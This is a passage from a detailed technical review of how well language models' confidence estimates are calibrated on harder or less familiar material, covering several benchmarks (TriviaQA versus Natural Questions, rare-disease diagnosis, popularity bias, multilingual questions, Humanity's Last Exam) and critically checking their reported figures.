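| Mistral 7B | 0.044 → 0.328 | 0.621 → 0.633 | 0.042 → 0.097 | 0.547 → 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 → 0.539 | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.164 → 0.294 | 0.658 → 0.615 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 → 0.205 | 0.765 → 0.670 | 0.310 → 0.365 | 0.543 → 0.602 |
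| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 0.311 → 0.391 | 0.595 → 0.611 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 0.047 → 0.073 | 0.527 → 0.500 |

ECE is higher on Natural Questions in every row, for both kinds of confidence. Across the full benchmark, Abbasli and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and uncorrected confidence on both sets, and ECE rose in all 16, from an average of 0.14 to 0.28. With the corrected confidences included, it rose in 22 of 24 combinations.

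Discrimination did not show the same change. In the tables of Abbasli and colleagues, AUROC was lower on Natural Questions for eight of the 16 uncorrected combinations and higher for the other eight, and it averaged 0.60 on both sets. They write that AUROC fell by 15% to 22%, but only DeepSeek-R1 without reasoning had a fall in that range, from 0.594 to 0.488, or 18%. The next largest fall was 12%, for GPT-4o's likelihoods. Counting their third set of questions, TruthfulQA, as in domain does not support the stated range either, because the likelihoods of Mistral, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o all have a higher AUROC on Natural Questions than on average over the other two sets.

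Individual changes in AUROC mean little because the test used 500 questions from Natural Questions. If a model answers a fifth of them correctly, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.03. The averages are more informative. They resemble the worked example at the start, where ECE rose and AUROC stayed the same, except that the ranking here was poor to begin with.

Semantic entropy was an exception to the rise in ECE. Abbasli and colleagues computed it from ten answers per question and converted the entropy H over the M meanings into a confidence:

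confidence = 1 − H / ln M

ECE was lower on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA for all three models tested this way. It fell from 0.213 to 0.028 for Llama, from 0.025 to 0.023 for Mistral and from 0.328 to 0.263 for GPT-5.2. The formula may explain part of this, because it tends to give low confidence, which lowers ECE on questions that models usually get wrong. For example, if a model puts 0.9 on one meaning and 0.1 on another, H is 0.33, ln 2 is 0.69 and the confidence is only 0.53. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the table also lists a Brier score of 0.480, but with ten bins an ECE of 0.025 allows a Brier score of at most about 0.33, so at least one of the two scores must be wrong.

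### Out of domain or only harder

In their list of contributions, Abbasli and colleagues suggest that difficulty, distribution shift and ambiguity all play a part in the higher ECE. In their analysis, they go further and describe the result as "confirming that vocabulary mismatch and training domain divergence degrade calibration". They did not measure vocabulary mismatch or compare either set of questions with any model's training data, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

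Natural Questions is also an odd choice of unfamiliar material. Its answers are in Wikipedia, which developers commonly include in pretraining data, and its questions are ones that people typed into Google. An uncorrected likelihood isn't fitted to any dataset, so calling TriviaQA "in domain" for it makes no sense. The term could apply to the corrected confidences, because corrections are fitted to data. But Abbasli and colleagues set aside 500 questions from Natural Questions for training and 500 for testing, and if they fitted the corrections on the training questions, the test questions were in domain too.

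Difficulty, by contrast, clearly changed. The tables don't list accuracy, but we can estimate it from the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which they do list. AURC is the average of the error rates among the most confident answer, the two most confident, the three most confident, and so on through all the answers. If confidence ranks answers no better than chance, AURC is close to the overall error rate. Llama's likelihoods rank answers barely better than chance, with AUROCs just above 0.5, and their AURC is 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on Natural Questions. Llama therefore answered roughly 48% of TriviaQA questions and 22% of Natural Questions correctly.

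Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so Llama's average confidence was between about 0.43 and 0.52 on TriviaQA and at most about 0.41 on Natural Questions. If Llama was overconfident throughout Natural Questions, its confidence fell by between 2 and 11 points while its accuracy fell by 26 points. The pattern is stronger for Mistral. Its AUROC was nearly the same on both sets, so the rise in its AURC from 0.37 to 0.63 implies that its accuracy fell by about a quarter. Its ECE rose by 0.28, so its average confidence can hardly have changed.

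Harder questions, and confidence that did not fall enough to match, could therefore explain the results. Unfamiliarity may also have contributed, but this comparison can't show whether it did. One could test this by comparing questions from the two sets that a model answers with equal accuracy. If ECE were still higher on Natural Questions, difficulty alone could not explain the gap. The prompts would also need to match, since they contained ten solved examples for TriviaQA but five for Natural Questions, and Kadavath and colleagues found that examples in the prompt can improve calibration.

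For a user, the cause may matter less than the result, since a confidence of 0.8 is misleading on hard questions whether or not they are unfamiliar. But knowing the cause helps predict where confidence will be misleading. If difficulty is the cause, this should happen on hard questions in a popular field but not on easy questions in an obscure one.

### How the answers were graded

Abbasli and colleagues report that they graded answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap designed for machine translation, and a threshold of 0.3. BLEU counts what fraction of the answer's single words also occur in the reference answer, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. With p₁ to p₄ for these fractions and a penalty B for answers shorter than the reference,

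BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

This suits long translations better than short facts. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital is Canberra", one word in four matches and no longer sequence does, so BLEU is 0 and a right answer counts as wrong. Errors in the other direction are possible too. If the reference is "The Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1919" and the model gives the same sentence with 1920, then

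BLEU = (7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = 0.84

and the wrong answer passes easily.

Wording affected the scores. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, its average BLEU on TriviaQA fell from 0.72 to 0.05, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.65 to 0.04. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the low scores to BLEU's sensitivity to length, and say they also looked at exact match.

The BLEU threshold of 0.3 cannot have decided all the grades. GPT-4o's answers had an average BLEU of 0.042, so at most 14% of them could have reached the threshold. But the likelihoods for the same answers had an ECE of 0.027 and a Brier score of 0.263, which is possible only if a large share of the answers, probably about half, were graded correct. Some other rule must have accepted many of them, perhaps exact match or a comparison with a shorter extract from the response. The comparison between the two sets is therefore uncertain,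 because the grader may reject more correct answers on one than on the other.

On TruthfulQA, the grading seems to have failed completely. After temperature scaling, Mistral's likelihoods had a Brier score of 0.007 and an AUROC of 0.554. When confidence is almost unrelated to correctness, the Brier score can't be much lower than a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. A score of 0.007 therefore requires a to be below 1% or above 99%. The test half of TruthfulQA has about 408 questions, so all but about three answers received the same grade. Qwen2.5 has nearly the same figures. An AUROC that depends on about three answers is almost meaningless, which may be why the values on this set are so erratic. Llama's, for example, was 0.794 with likelihoods and 0.161 with stated confidence.

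Converting phrases to numbers adds another distortion. Abbasli and colleagues count "high" as 0.70 and "very high" as 1.00. A model that is right 85% of the time with either phrase would appear 15 points underconfident when it chooses "high" and 15 points overconfident when it chooses "very high". GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.391 on Natural Questions may therefore partly reflect how often it chose "very high". Fitting the phrases' values to the model's accuracy, as Tian and colleagues did, would reduce this distortion.

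Even so, ECE rose for every uncorrected confidence measure that Abbasli and colleagues tested on both sets, except semantic entropy, and a single grading error would not easily cause that. Their benchmark is reasonable evidence that calibration differs between ordinary sets of questions, and that users should not expect an ECE measured on trivia to hold elsewhere. It is poor evidence of how much of the difference comes from unfamiliarity, and it provides no support for the claimed loss of discrimination.

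### Which kind of confidence is better calibrated

Shorinwa and colleagues contrast Tian and colleagues' result with a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues that favoured token-based methods. They also cite a robotics case in which a model judged from images whether a robot had completed each step of a task. Token-based confidence also matched the outcomes better than self-reports in that case. Shorinwa and colleagues don't try to explain the conflict.

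Abbasli and colleagues' benchmark allows a cleaner comparison because they computed both logit-based and self-reported confidence for five models, using responses written after reasoning. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

| | TriviaQA, likelihood | TriviaQA, stated | Natural Questions, likelihood | Natural Questions, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.429 | 0.186 |
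| Mistral 7B | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.215 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.413 | 0.164 | 0.487 | 0.294 |
| GPT-4 | 0.217 | 0.144 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.310 | 0.117 | 0.365 |

Likelihood had the lower ECE in four of the nine comparisons and stated confidence in five. For Llama and Mistral, the order reversed between the two sets of questions. So the better method for a model may change from one set to another, even when both are short factual questions in English. Abbasli and colleagues recommend stated confidence after reasoning for ambiguous questions. On Natural Questions, the results for the three small models support this, but those for GPT-4o do not, since its stated confidence had three times the error of its likelihoods.

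Reasoning did not reliably improve the calibration of stated confidence. On Natural Questions, it lowered DeepSeek-R1's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.153 to 0.073 but raised GPT-5.2's from 0.342 to 0.391. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated, although Abbasli and colleagues write that GPT-4 and GPT-4o benefit from their scale. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral had a lower ECE than GPT-4 on all three uncorrected confidence measures.

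In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models ranged from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters and included open and closed models, and models with and without reasoning. The researchers compared token probabilities, confidence stated as a number, and hedging language, meaning expressions of doubt or certainty in the wording of the response. Hedging language did best on both calibration and discrimination.

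That result suggests that how a model is asked matters as much as whether the confidence comes from its logits or its words, since hedging clearly outperformed stated numbers even though both are self-reports. However, a hedge such as "probably" has to be converted to a number before its calibration error can be computed, and the conversion affects the result, as it did with Abbasli and colleagues' phrases. The conversion is less likely to explain hedging's better discrimination, because a conversion that keeps phrases in order cannot by itself improve their ranking.

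Tao and colleagues also found that confidence was more reliable on questions that call for reasoning than on questions that mainly call for knowledge. This matters for unfamiliar domains because missing knowledge is often the problem there. The result agrees with Mei and colleagues' finding that more reasoning did not help calibration on obscure facts. But the comparison used only MMLU-Pro, which does not sort its questions by how rare the knowledge is, so it does not show whether unfamiliarity itself affects calibration.

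"Token probability" can also refer to several different measures, which makes results from different papers hard to combine. Geng and colleagues describe three common ways of scoring MMLU. The original method compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, a second considers the model's whole vocabulary, and a third uses the length-normalized probability of the full answer. The choice can change which model ranks highest. The experiments described earlier also had mixed results, so there is no basis for calling either token probabilities or self-reported confidence better calibrated in general. Anyone claiming that one is better needs to specify the model, the questions, how they were asked and the grader.

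### Claims and evidence side by side

| Source | Claim | Kind of evidence | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | The field needs a benchmark across tasks and domains | Review without experiments | None |
| Shorinwa and colleagues | Self-reports are worse calibrated in low-data languages | Review citing one experiment | Language, in the cited study |
| Liu and colleagues | Unfamiliar topics may bring overconfident errors | Statement without a citation | None |
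| Xia, Xu and colleagues | Comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty | Own experiments | Several datasets and domains |
| Abbasli and colleagues | Calibration and discrimination are worse out of domain | Own benchmark; supports a rise in ECE but no general fall in AUROC | TriviaQA to Natural Questions, mixed with difficulty |
| Tao and colleagues | Hedging language is more reliable than stated numbers or token probabilities | Own experiments on 80 models | None; knowledge and reasoning questions within one benchmark |

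## Rare facts, specialist fields and less-represented languages

The comparison between TriviaQA and Natural Questions could not separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. Other researchers have sorted questions by how much text probably exists about their subject, using the popularity of a product, the number of people who have a disease, or the number of Wikipedia editions that cover a person. These measures are proxies, and obscure questions are usually harder too, but some of the studies contain evidence that helps separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

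### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend films, toys and local businesses. Each model saw a user's 30 most recent choices and returned ten items with a stated confidence from 0 to 100. An item counted as correct if it existed in the catalogue, which was MovieLens for films, Amazon for toys and Yelp for businesses. Each model made nearly 3,000 recommendations per catalogue, for about 300 users.

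Depending on the model, 97% to 99% of the recommended films existed in the catalogue, compared with 61% to 88% of the businesses and 39% to 51% of the toys. Average confidence ranged only from 67 to 86 across the twelve combinations of model and catalogue, and varied more between models than between catalogues. All four models were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

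Ravikumar also hid one item from each user's history and grouped the users by that item's popularity. For toys, 52% of Mistral Large's recommendations existed when the hidden item was popular and 28% when it was unpopular. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 50% and 40%. Stated confidence hardly changed. The table shows ECE.

| | Toys, popular | Toys, unpopular | Businesses, popular | Businesses, unpopular |
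|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.342 | 0.588 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.331 | 0.496 | 0.120 | 0.112 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.418 | 0.571 | 0.182 | 0.224 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.238 | 0.349 | 0.185 | 0.193 |

Mistral's ECE for toys rose by 0.25 and its accuracy fell by 0.24, as one would expect if its confidence stayed the same. The changes for businesses were small. Llama's ECE even fell slightly, which can happen when an underconfident model becomes less accurate.

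The models had not seen the catalogues, and Ravikumar suggests that their confidence scores reflected how good each recommendation was, not how likely the title was to exist. Mentioning the catalogue in the prompt did not solve this problem. The share of Claude's Yelp recommendations that existed rose to 91%, but its average confidence in them fell from 67 to 53.

The result for toys also depends on the method used to check whether a title exists. A common text-matching rule accepted 94% of a sample of toy titles, while a human annotator accepted 49%. With that rule, the same models would have looked underconfident about toys. Ravikumar instead used a language model as the judge, and its overall acceptance rate was close to the annotator's.

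In *One Score, Two Decisions*, a study of rare diseases, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of patients' findings, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for up to five possible diagnoses. They asked for a separate confidence for each diagnosis, so it is clear what each confidence refers to. They drew 2,000 patients from 10,374 published records with confirmed diagnoses. Of these patients, 939 had an ultra-rare disease, which affects fewer than 10 people per million.

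Eight small open models ranked the correct disease first in 7% to 41% of the less rare cases, but in only 0.7% to 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. For one of them, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, accuracy fell from 41% to 4%, and the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.42 to 0.73. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 83% to 77%. These confidence estimates are approximate because Jiang and colleagues used a slightly looser definition of a correct diagnosis when they computed ECE.

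The ultra-rare cases don't seem to be inherently harder. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple program that compares a patient's findings with published profiles of each disease. It ranked the right disease first in 42% of the less rare cases and 49% of the ultra-rare ones. Some profiles draw on the same case reports as the patient records, which raises the program's accuracy. One correction for this overlap lowered the figures to 31% and 26%, and a stricter one to 6% and 5%. After either correction, the program did only slightly worse on ultra-rare diseases than on less rare ones, whereas the language models had a much larger gap.

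The models' accuracy may depend less on how common a disease is than on how much people write about it. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disorder, accounts for over a third of the less rare cases in the full collection. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%. They also cite RareArena, which found that accuracy did not decline as diseases became less common but was linked to how often they appear in PubMed. Both results suggest that familiarity explains part of the difference in accuracy, though neither directly measures what the models saw in training.

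Token probabilities can stay high on obscure questions too. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,309). The films were the best known and the players the least, judged by the number of Wikipedia editions that cover them. Confidence was the arithmetic mean of the answer's token probabilities.

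| | Films, accuracy | Films, confidence | Songs, accuracy | Songs, confidence | Birthplaces, accuracy | Birthplaces, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
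| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy was 59 points lower on questions about basketball players' birthplaces than on questions about film directors, but its confidence was only 20 points lower. Llama's confidence fell by 30 points, the most of any model, but its accuracy fell by 58. Qwen2.5 7B was slightly more confident about birthplaces, although it got almost all of them wrong. However, the two sets differ in more than popularity, because an article about a film nearly always names the director, while few texts about a basketball player mention where he was born.

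### Whether confidence still ranks answers

On the ultra-rare diseases, how well stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers varied by model. The AUROC was 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.57 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but 0.78 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL 32B.

The token probabilities of Qwen2.5-VL 32B gave the opposite result, with an AUROC of 0.79 on the less rare diseases and 0.36 on the ultra-rare ones. On the ultra-rare diseases, a doctor who trusted the answers with the highest probabilities would have done worse than by picking at random. This result comes from one model with only about 40 right answers among the ultra-rare cases, but the confidence interval for the 0.36 lies entirely below 0.5.

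Even the excellent ranking by stated confidence was of limited use, because there were so few right answers to find. If a model is right on a fraction p of all cases and a clinic acts on a fraction c of them, the accuracy of the answers it acts on cannot exceed

min(1, p / c)

Qwen2.5-VL 32B got 4.3% of diagnoses right. If a clinic acted on a tenth of the cases, at most 43% of those diagnoses could be right, even with a perfect confidence measure. Jiang and colleagues found that among the 16% of answers in which the model was most confident, 16% were right. These made up about 60% of all its right answers.

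Ranking was much worse on specialist medical questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng et al., 2026) compared MedQA, which has questions from the US medical licensing exam, with MedXpertQA, whose ten-option questions require specialist knowledge. It measured Qwen2.5 32B's confidence by the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely options, on 500 questions from each set. For the other five models, it used stated confidence on 200 questions from each.

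| | MedQA, accuracy | MedQA, AUROC | MedXpertQA, accuracy | MedXpertQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72% | 0.78 | 15% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 95% | 0.87 | 58% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95% | 0.84 | 45% | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87% | 0.82 | 31% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96% | 0.54 | 41% | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91% | 0.46 | 31% | 0.49 |

She and her colleagues conclude that the confidence of Qwen2.5 32B contains no information about correctness on the specialist questions. They tried four other measures on 200 of these questions, including stated confidence and agreement between samples, and got AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.52. The exact values are uncertain because their tables give three different AUROCs for the same probability difference (0.51, 0.45 and 0.39).

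Lucky guesses may account for some of this. Suppose the model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at random among ten options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

k + 0.1 × (1 − k) = 0.148

which gives k = 0.053. Only 36% of its right answers come from knowledge, and the other 64% are lucky. No measure of confidence can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even an ideal measure would have an AUROC of only

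0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

This is a simplification, because a model can also rule out some options before it guesses. But it shows that an AUROC near 0.5 is less surprising when accuracy is close to chance. Luck cannot explain the results for the stronger models. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.96 for Qwen3.7-Plus, far above the 0.61 that She and colleagues measured.

The results for DeepSeek and Kimi are weak evidence about any change between the two sets. Both models' confidence already separated correct from incorrect answers poorly on MedQA, and DeepSeek made only 8 errors there, so its AUROC of 0.54 is very imprecise.

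She and colleagues describe a high AUROC as good calibration, but they report no calibration errors, so their study doesn't show whether the models were more overconfident on the specialist questions. It also doesn't show that a specialist subject is enough to worsen the ranking. On health and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 32B was right 81% of the time and its AUROC was 0.89. MedXpertQA is harder than the other sets, and nobody has measured whether its subjects are also rarer in the training data.

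The cause makes little difference for a system that looks up documents only when the model is unsure. Providing documents raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B on MedXpertQA from 15% to 26%. The model's confidence was so uninformative that She et al. got the best result by looking up documents for every question.

### Well-known wrong answers

Besides the rarity of the question, the popularity of the answer may affect a model's confidence. A model that hasn't learned who directed an obscure film may name a famous director and give that name a high probability because it appeared often in the training data.

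Wrong answers tend to be well known, but not always. Ni and colleagues tested five open models and found that between 44% and 79% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, depending on the model and the questions. When GPT-3.5 gave the wrong birthplace, the median city it named had articles in 186 Wikipedia editions, compared with 75 for the right city, and it named the same cities repeatedly. When it gave the wrong film director, the person it named was typically less famous than the right one, with a median of 5 compared with 21.

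Ni and colleagues then examined which factors predicted high confidence in wrong answers. The best predictor for songs, and for GPT-3.5 on films, was co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. With the popularity of the subject and the answer held constant, co-occurrence correlated with confidence at between 0.14 and 0.66 for films and songs. For birthplaces the correlation was close to zero, probably because so few articles mention both a player and his birthplace.

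They suggest that popular but wrong answers contribute to overconfidence. The correlation does not establish this, because co-occurrence is also a sign that an answer is right, so confidence should rise with it. Showing that co-occurrence inflates confidence would require finding that, among answers with the same confidence, those with high co-occurrence are wrong more often.

Some of the study's figures come close to this test, and they mostly suggest the opposite. Ni and colleagues divided each open model's answers into four groups by confidence. Within nearly every group, the right answers had higher average co-occurrence than the wrong ones, so the models' confidence seems to reflect co-occurrence too little rather than too much. Combining confidence with the co-occurrence count raised average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88, which supports this interpretation.

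The popularity of the answer alone gives more support to their suggestion. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on films, wrong answers were more popular than right ones in seven of the eight groups, so fame may have made these models too confident. The other models showed no consistent pattern on films. For birthplaces, right answers were more popular than wrong ones at every level of confidence.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) separates popularity from correctness by changing the wrong options in four-option questions while keeping the questions the same. Popularity is measured by Wikipedia page views. The three wrong options are all more popular than the right answer in one version and all less popular in another. The table gives accuracy on 874 questions from MuSiQue, which require several facts to answer.

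| | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options lowered the accuracy of Claude and Gemini by about 9 points compared with unpopular ones, but did not lower the accuracy of the four small models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name with no connection to the question may be easy to rule out, which would offset its appeal.

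They also report that confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular options to 3% for the most popular. Much of this drop comes from the design. When every wrong option is more popular than the right one, a very popular choice is almost certain to be wrong, so even a model that guessed at random would show a steep drop. The experiment shows that popular wrong options can mislead strong models, but because confidence stayed nearly flat, it does not show that popularity raises confidence.

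### Rarity and popularity together

Rarity and popularity can both contribute to the same error. A model is less likely to answer a rare question correctly, and its confidence may stay high because the wrong answer it gives is a popular one.

As an invented example, suppose a model gives well-known answers with a confidence of 0.9 and little-known ones with 0.6, whatever the question. On familiar questions, these confidences match its accuracy. On obscure questions, the model falls back on well-known answers more often, and they are seldom right despite the 0.9 confidence.

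| | Familiar questions | Obscure questions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known answers, confidence 0.9 | 50, of which 45 right | 70, of which 14 right |
| Little-known answers, confidence 0.6 | 50, of which 30 right | 30, of which 15 right |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Average confidence | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.52 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Average confidence rises although accuracy falls by 46 points. Most of the miscalibration comes from the lower accuracy. If the model had still given 50 answers of each type, with 20% of the well-known and 50% of the little-known ones right, ECE would have been 0.40. The extra well-known answers add the other 0.12. The answers with the highest confidence are also now the least likely to be right.

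Something similar may explain why Qwen2.5-VL 32B gave higher token probabilities to wrong diagnoses than to right ones. In an ultra-rare case, a model that names a common disease is always wrong. If it also gives higher probabilities to the names of common diseases, its wrong answers will score above its right ones. This bias does less harm on less rare diseases, where the familiar name is often right. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The model's stated confidence ranked the same diagnoses well, so it evidently did not have this problem.

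The correlations reported by Ni and colleagues also fit a combination of the two effects. When they held the answer's popularity and co-occurrence constant, confidence was higher for better-known subjects in all 15 combinations of model and question set, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.26. The models therefore become less confident about obscure subjects, but apparently not by enough. For films, the subject's popularity had correlations of 0.09 to 0.14 with confidence and 0.09 to 0.32 with accuracy, though these two sets of correlations use slightly different controls and are only roughly comparable.

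No study has varied both factors independently. A study could ask a model who directed obscure films by famous directors and famous films by obscure directors, then group the answers by how famous the named director is. If rarity alone caused overconfidence, it would depend on the film and not on the director named.

### Languages and local knowledge

Language is another proxy for how much relevant text a model saw in training, but there is less evidence on it. Shorinwa and colleagues report poorer calibration for languages such as Hindi and Amharic, and lower accuracy alone could produce this. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) cites a fall in accuracy on educational tasks from 71% in English to 50% in Telugu. A model that was calibrated in English and kept the same average confidence in Telugu would be overconfident by 21 percentage points.

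Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones, so they measure whether a model can use facts from English texts in another language. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers instead wrote 1,064 questions from local sources such as national encyclopedias, government sites and regional forums. The questions cover subjects such as local history, customs and expressions in 11 languages, including Thai, Korean, Malay and Portuguese. Each has one short answer that does not change over time.

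Chen and colleagues asked each of 21 models every question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 68% correctly, GPT-5.5 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the grader, but it only checked whether each response contained the reference answer. Chen and colleagues report that models remained highly certain on unfamiliar cultural questions. At these levels of accuracy, high certainty means large calibration errors. If GPT-5.5 stated 90% for every answer, for example, it would be overconfident by 35 percentage points.

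Declining to answer is a crude way of expressing low confidence, and some models did it more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 39% of the questions and was right on 65% of those it did answer. GPT-5.5 declined only 2% and was right on 56% of the rest. As a result, Claude gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5, but also fewer right ones.

The way Chen and colleagues chose the questions probably exaggerates overconfidence. They tried each question on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and flagged it for possible revision or replacement if models answered it correctly in more than three of five runs. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.9 would get 900 right. If 80% of the questions it got right were then removed, 180 right answers and 100 wrong ones would remain. The same model would now be right only 64% of the time and look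 overconfident. The real effect is likely to be smaller, since people reviewed the flagged questions and could keep them, and most of the models tested were not used for the selection.

Godoy found that confidence matched accuracy much better on Brazilian exams. The benchmark, Alvorada-Bench, has 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five university entrance exams held between 1981 and 2025. Twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek answered each question with three different prompts and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. More than 90% of the answers with the lowest uncertainty were right, and accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose.

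Godoy calls this good calibration but gives no ECE. A steady fall in accuracy as confidence falls shows good discrimination but doesn't establish good calibration. Accuracy above 90% at the highest confidence is also fairly easy to reach on a test where the models averaged 81% accuracy.

Language is unlikely to explain why the two benchmarks differ, because MSQA also contains questions in Portuguese. Accuracy probably explains much of the difference, because the same high confidence nearly matches an accuracy of 81% but far exceeds one of 50%. Similarly, Ravikumar's four models had almost the same average confidence about films and toys, but looked underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

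The exams are also more familiar, since they are public, with official answer keys, and Godoy warns that models may have seen them in training. The models had little trouble with the Brazilian content itself, correctly answering 94% of the questions in history, geography and other human sciences.

The difficulty of the exam questions came mostly from calculation. Average accuracy was 63% in mathematics and 61% on the entrance exam of a military engineering institute. The need for a long calculation is often clear from the question, so a model can lower its confidence. A question about a village custom may look as simple as one about a national holiday, with no sign in the wording that the model lacks the fact. This difference would be consistent with the finding by Tao and colleagues that confidence was more reliable on questions that require reasoning than on those that require knowledge.

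One could test these explanations by giving the same models the Portuguese questions from MSQA and the human sciences questions from the exams, all without answer options, and comparing confidence on questions of equal difficulty. If the models were still more overconfident on the MSQA questions, language, format and difficulty could not explain the difference, and unfamiliar content would be the most likely cause.

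## Very hard questions and future events

Humanity's Last Exam includes both long calculations and obscure facts. The first models tested on it got more than nine in ten answers wrong while stating high confidence in most of them. The organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, so these results are weaker evidence of miscalibration on unfamiliar material than they appear.

### Humanity's Last Exam

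*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. About a quarter are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer.

In the journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the prompt asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference and records the stated confidence. If the response doesn't state one, o3-mini records 100%, so a wrong answer with no stated confidence is scored as if the model had been certain of it.

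The organisers report the root-mean-square calibration error, which also gives limits on a model's average confidence. With accuracy A, calibration error R and average confidence C,

A + R² ≤ C ≤ A + R

GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.027 and a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.89, so its average confidence was between 0.82 and 0.92. The upper limit always holds, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the root-mean-square gap. The lower limit assumes that the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

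The table applies this to 13 models. The first eight rows come from the journal version, published in January 2026. The other five use Scale AI's figures of 1 May 2026, as given in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| | Used to screen questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 | 82–92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 | 75–88% |
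| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 | 82–93% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 | 77–91% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73 | 62–82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75 | 64–83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72 | 73–94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50 | 50–75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 24.4% | 67 | 69–91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 36.2% | 47 | 58–83% |
| Muse Spark | No | 40.6% | 50 | 66–91% |
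| GPT-5.4 Pro | No | 44.3% | 38 | 59–82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No | 46.4% | 51 | 72–97% |

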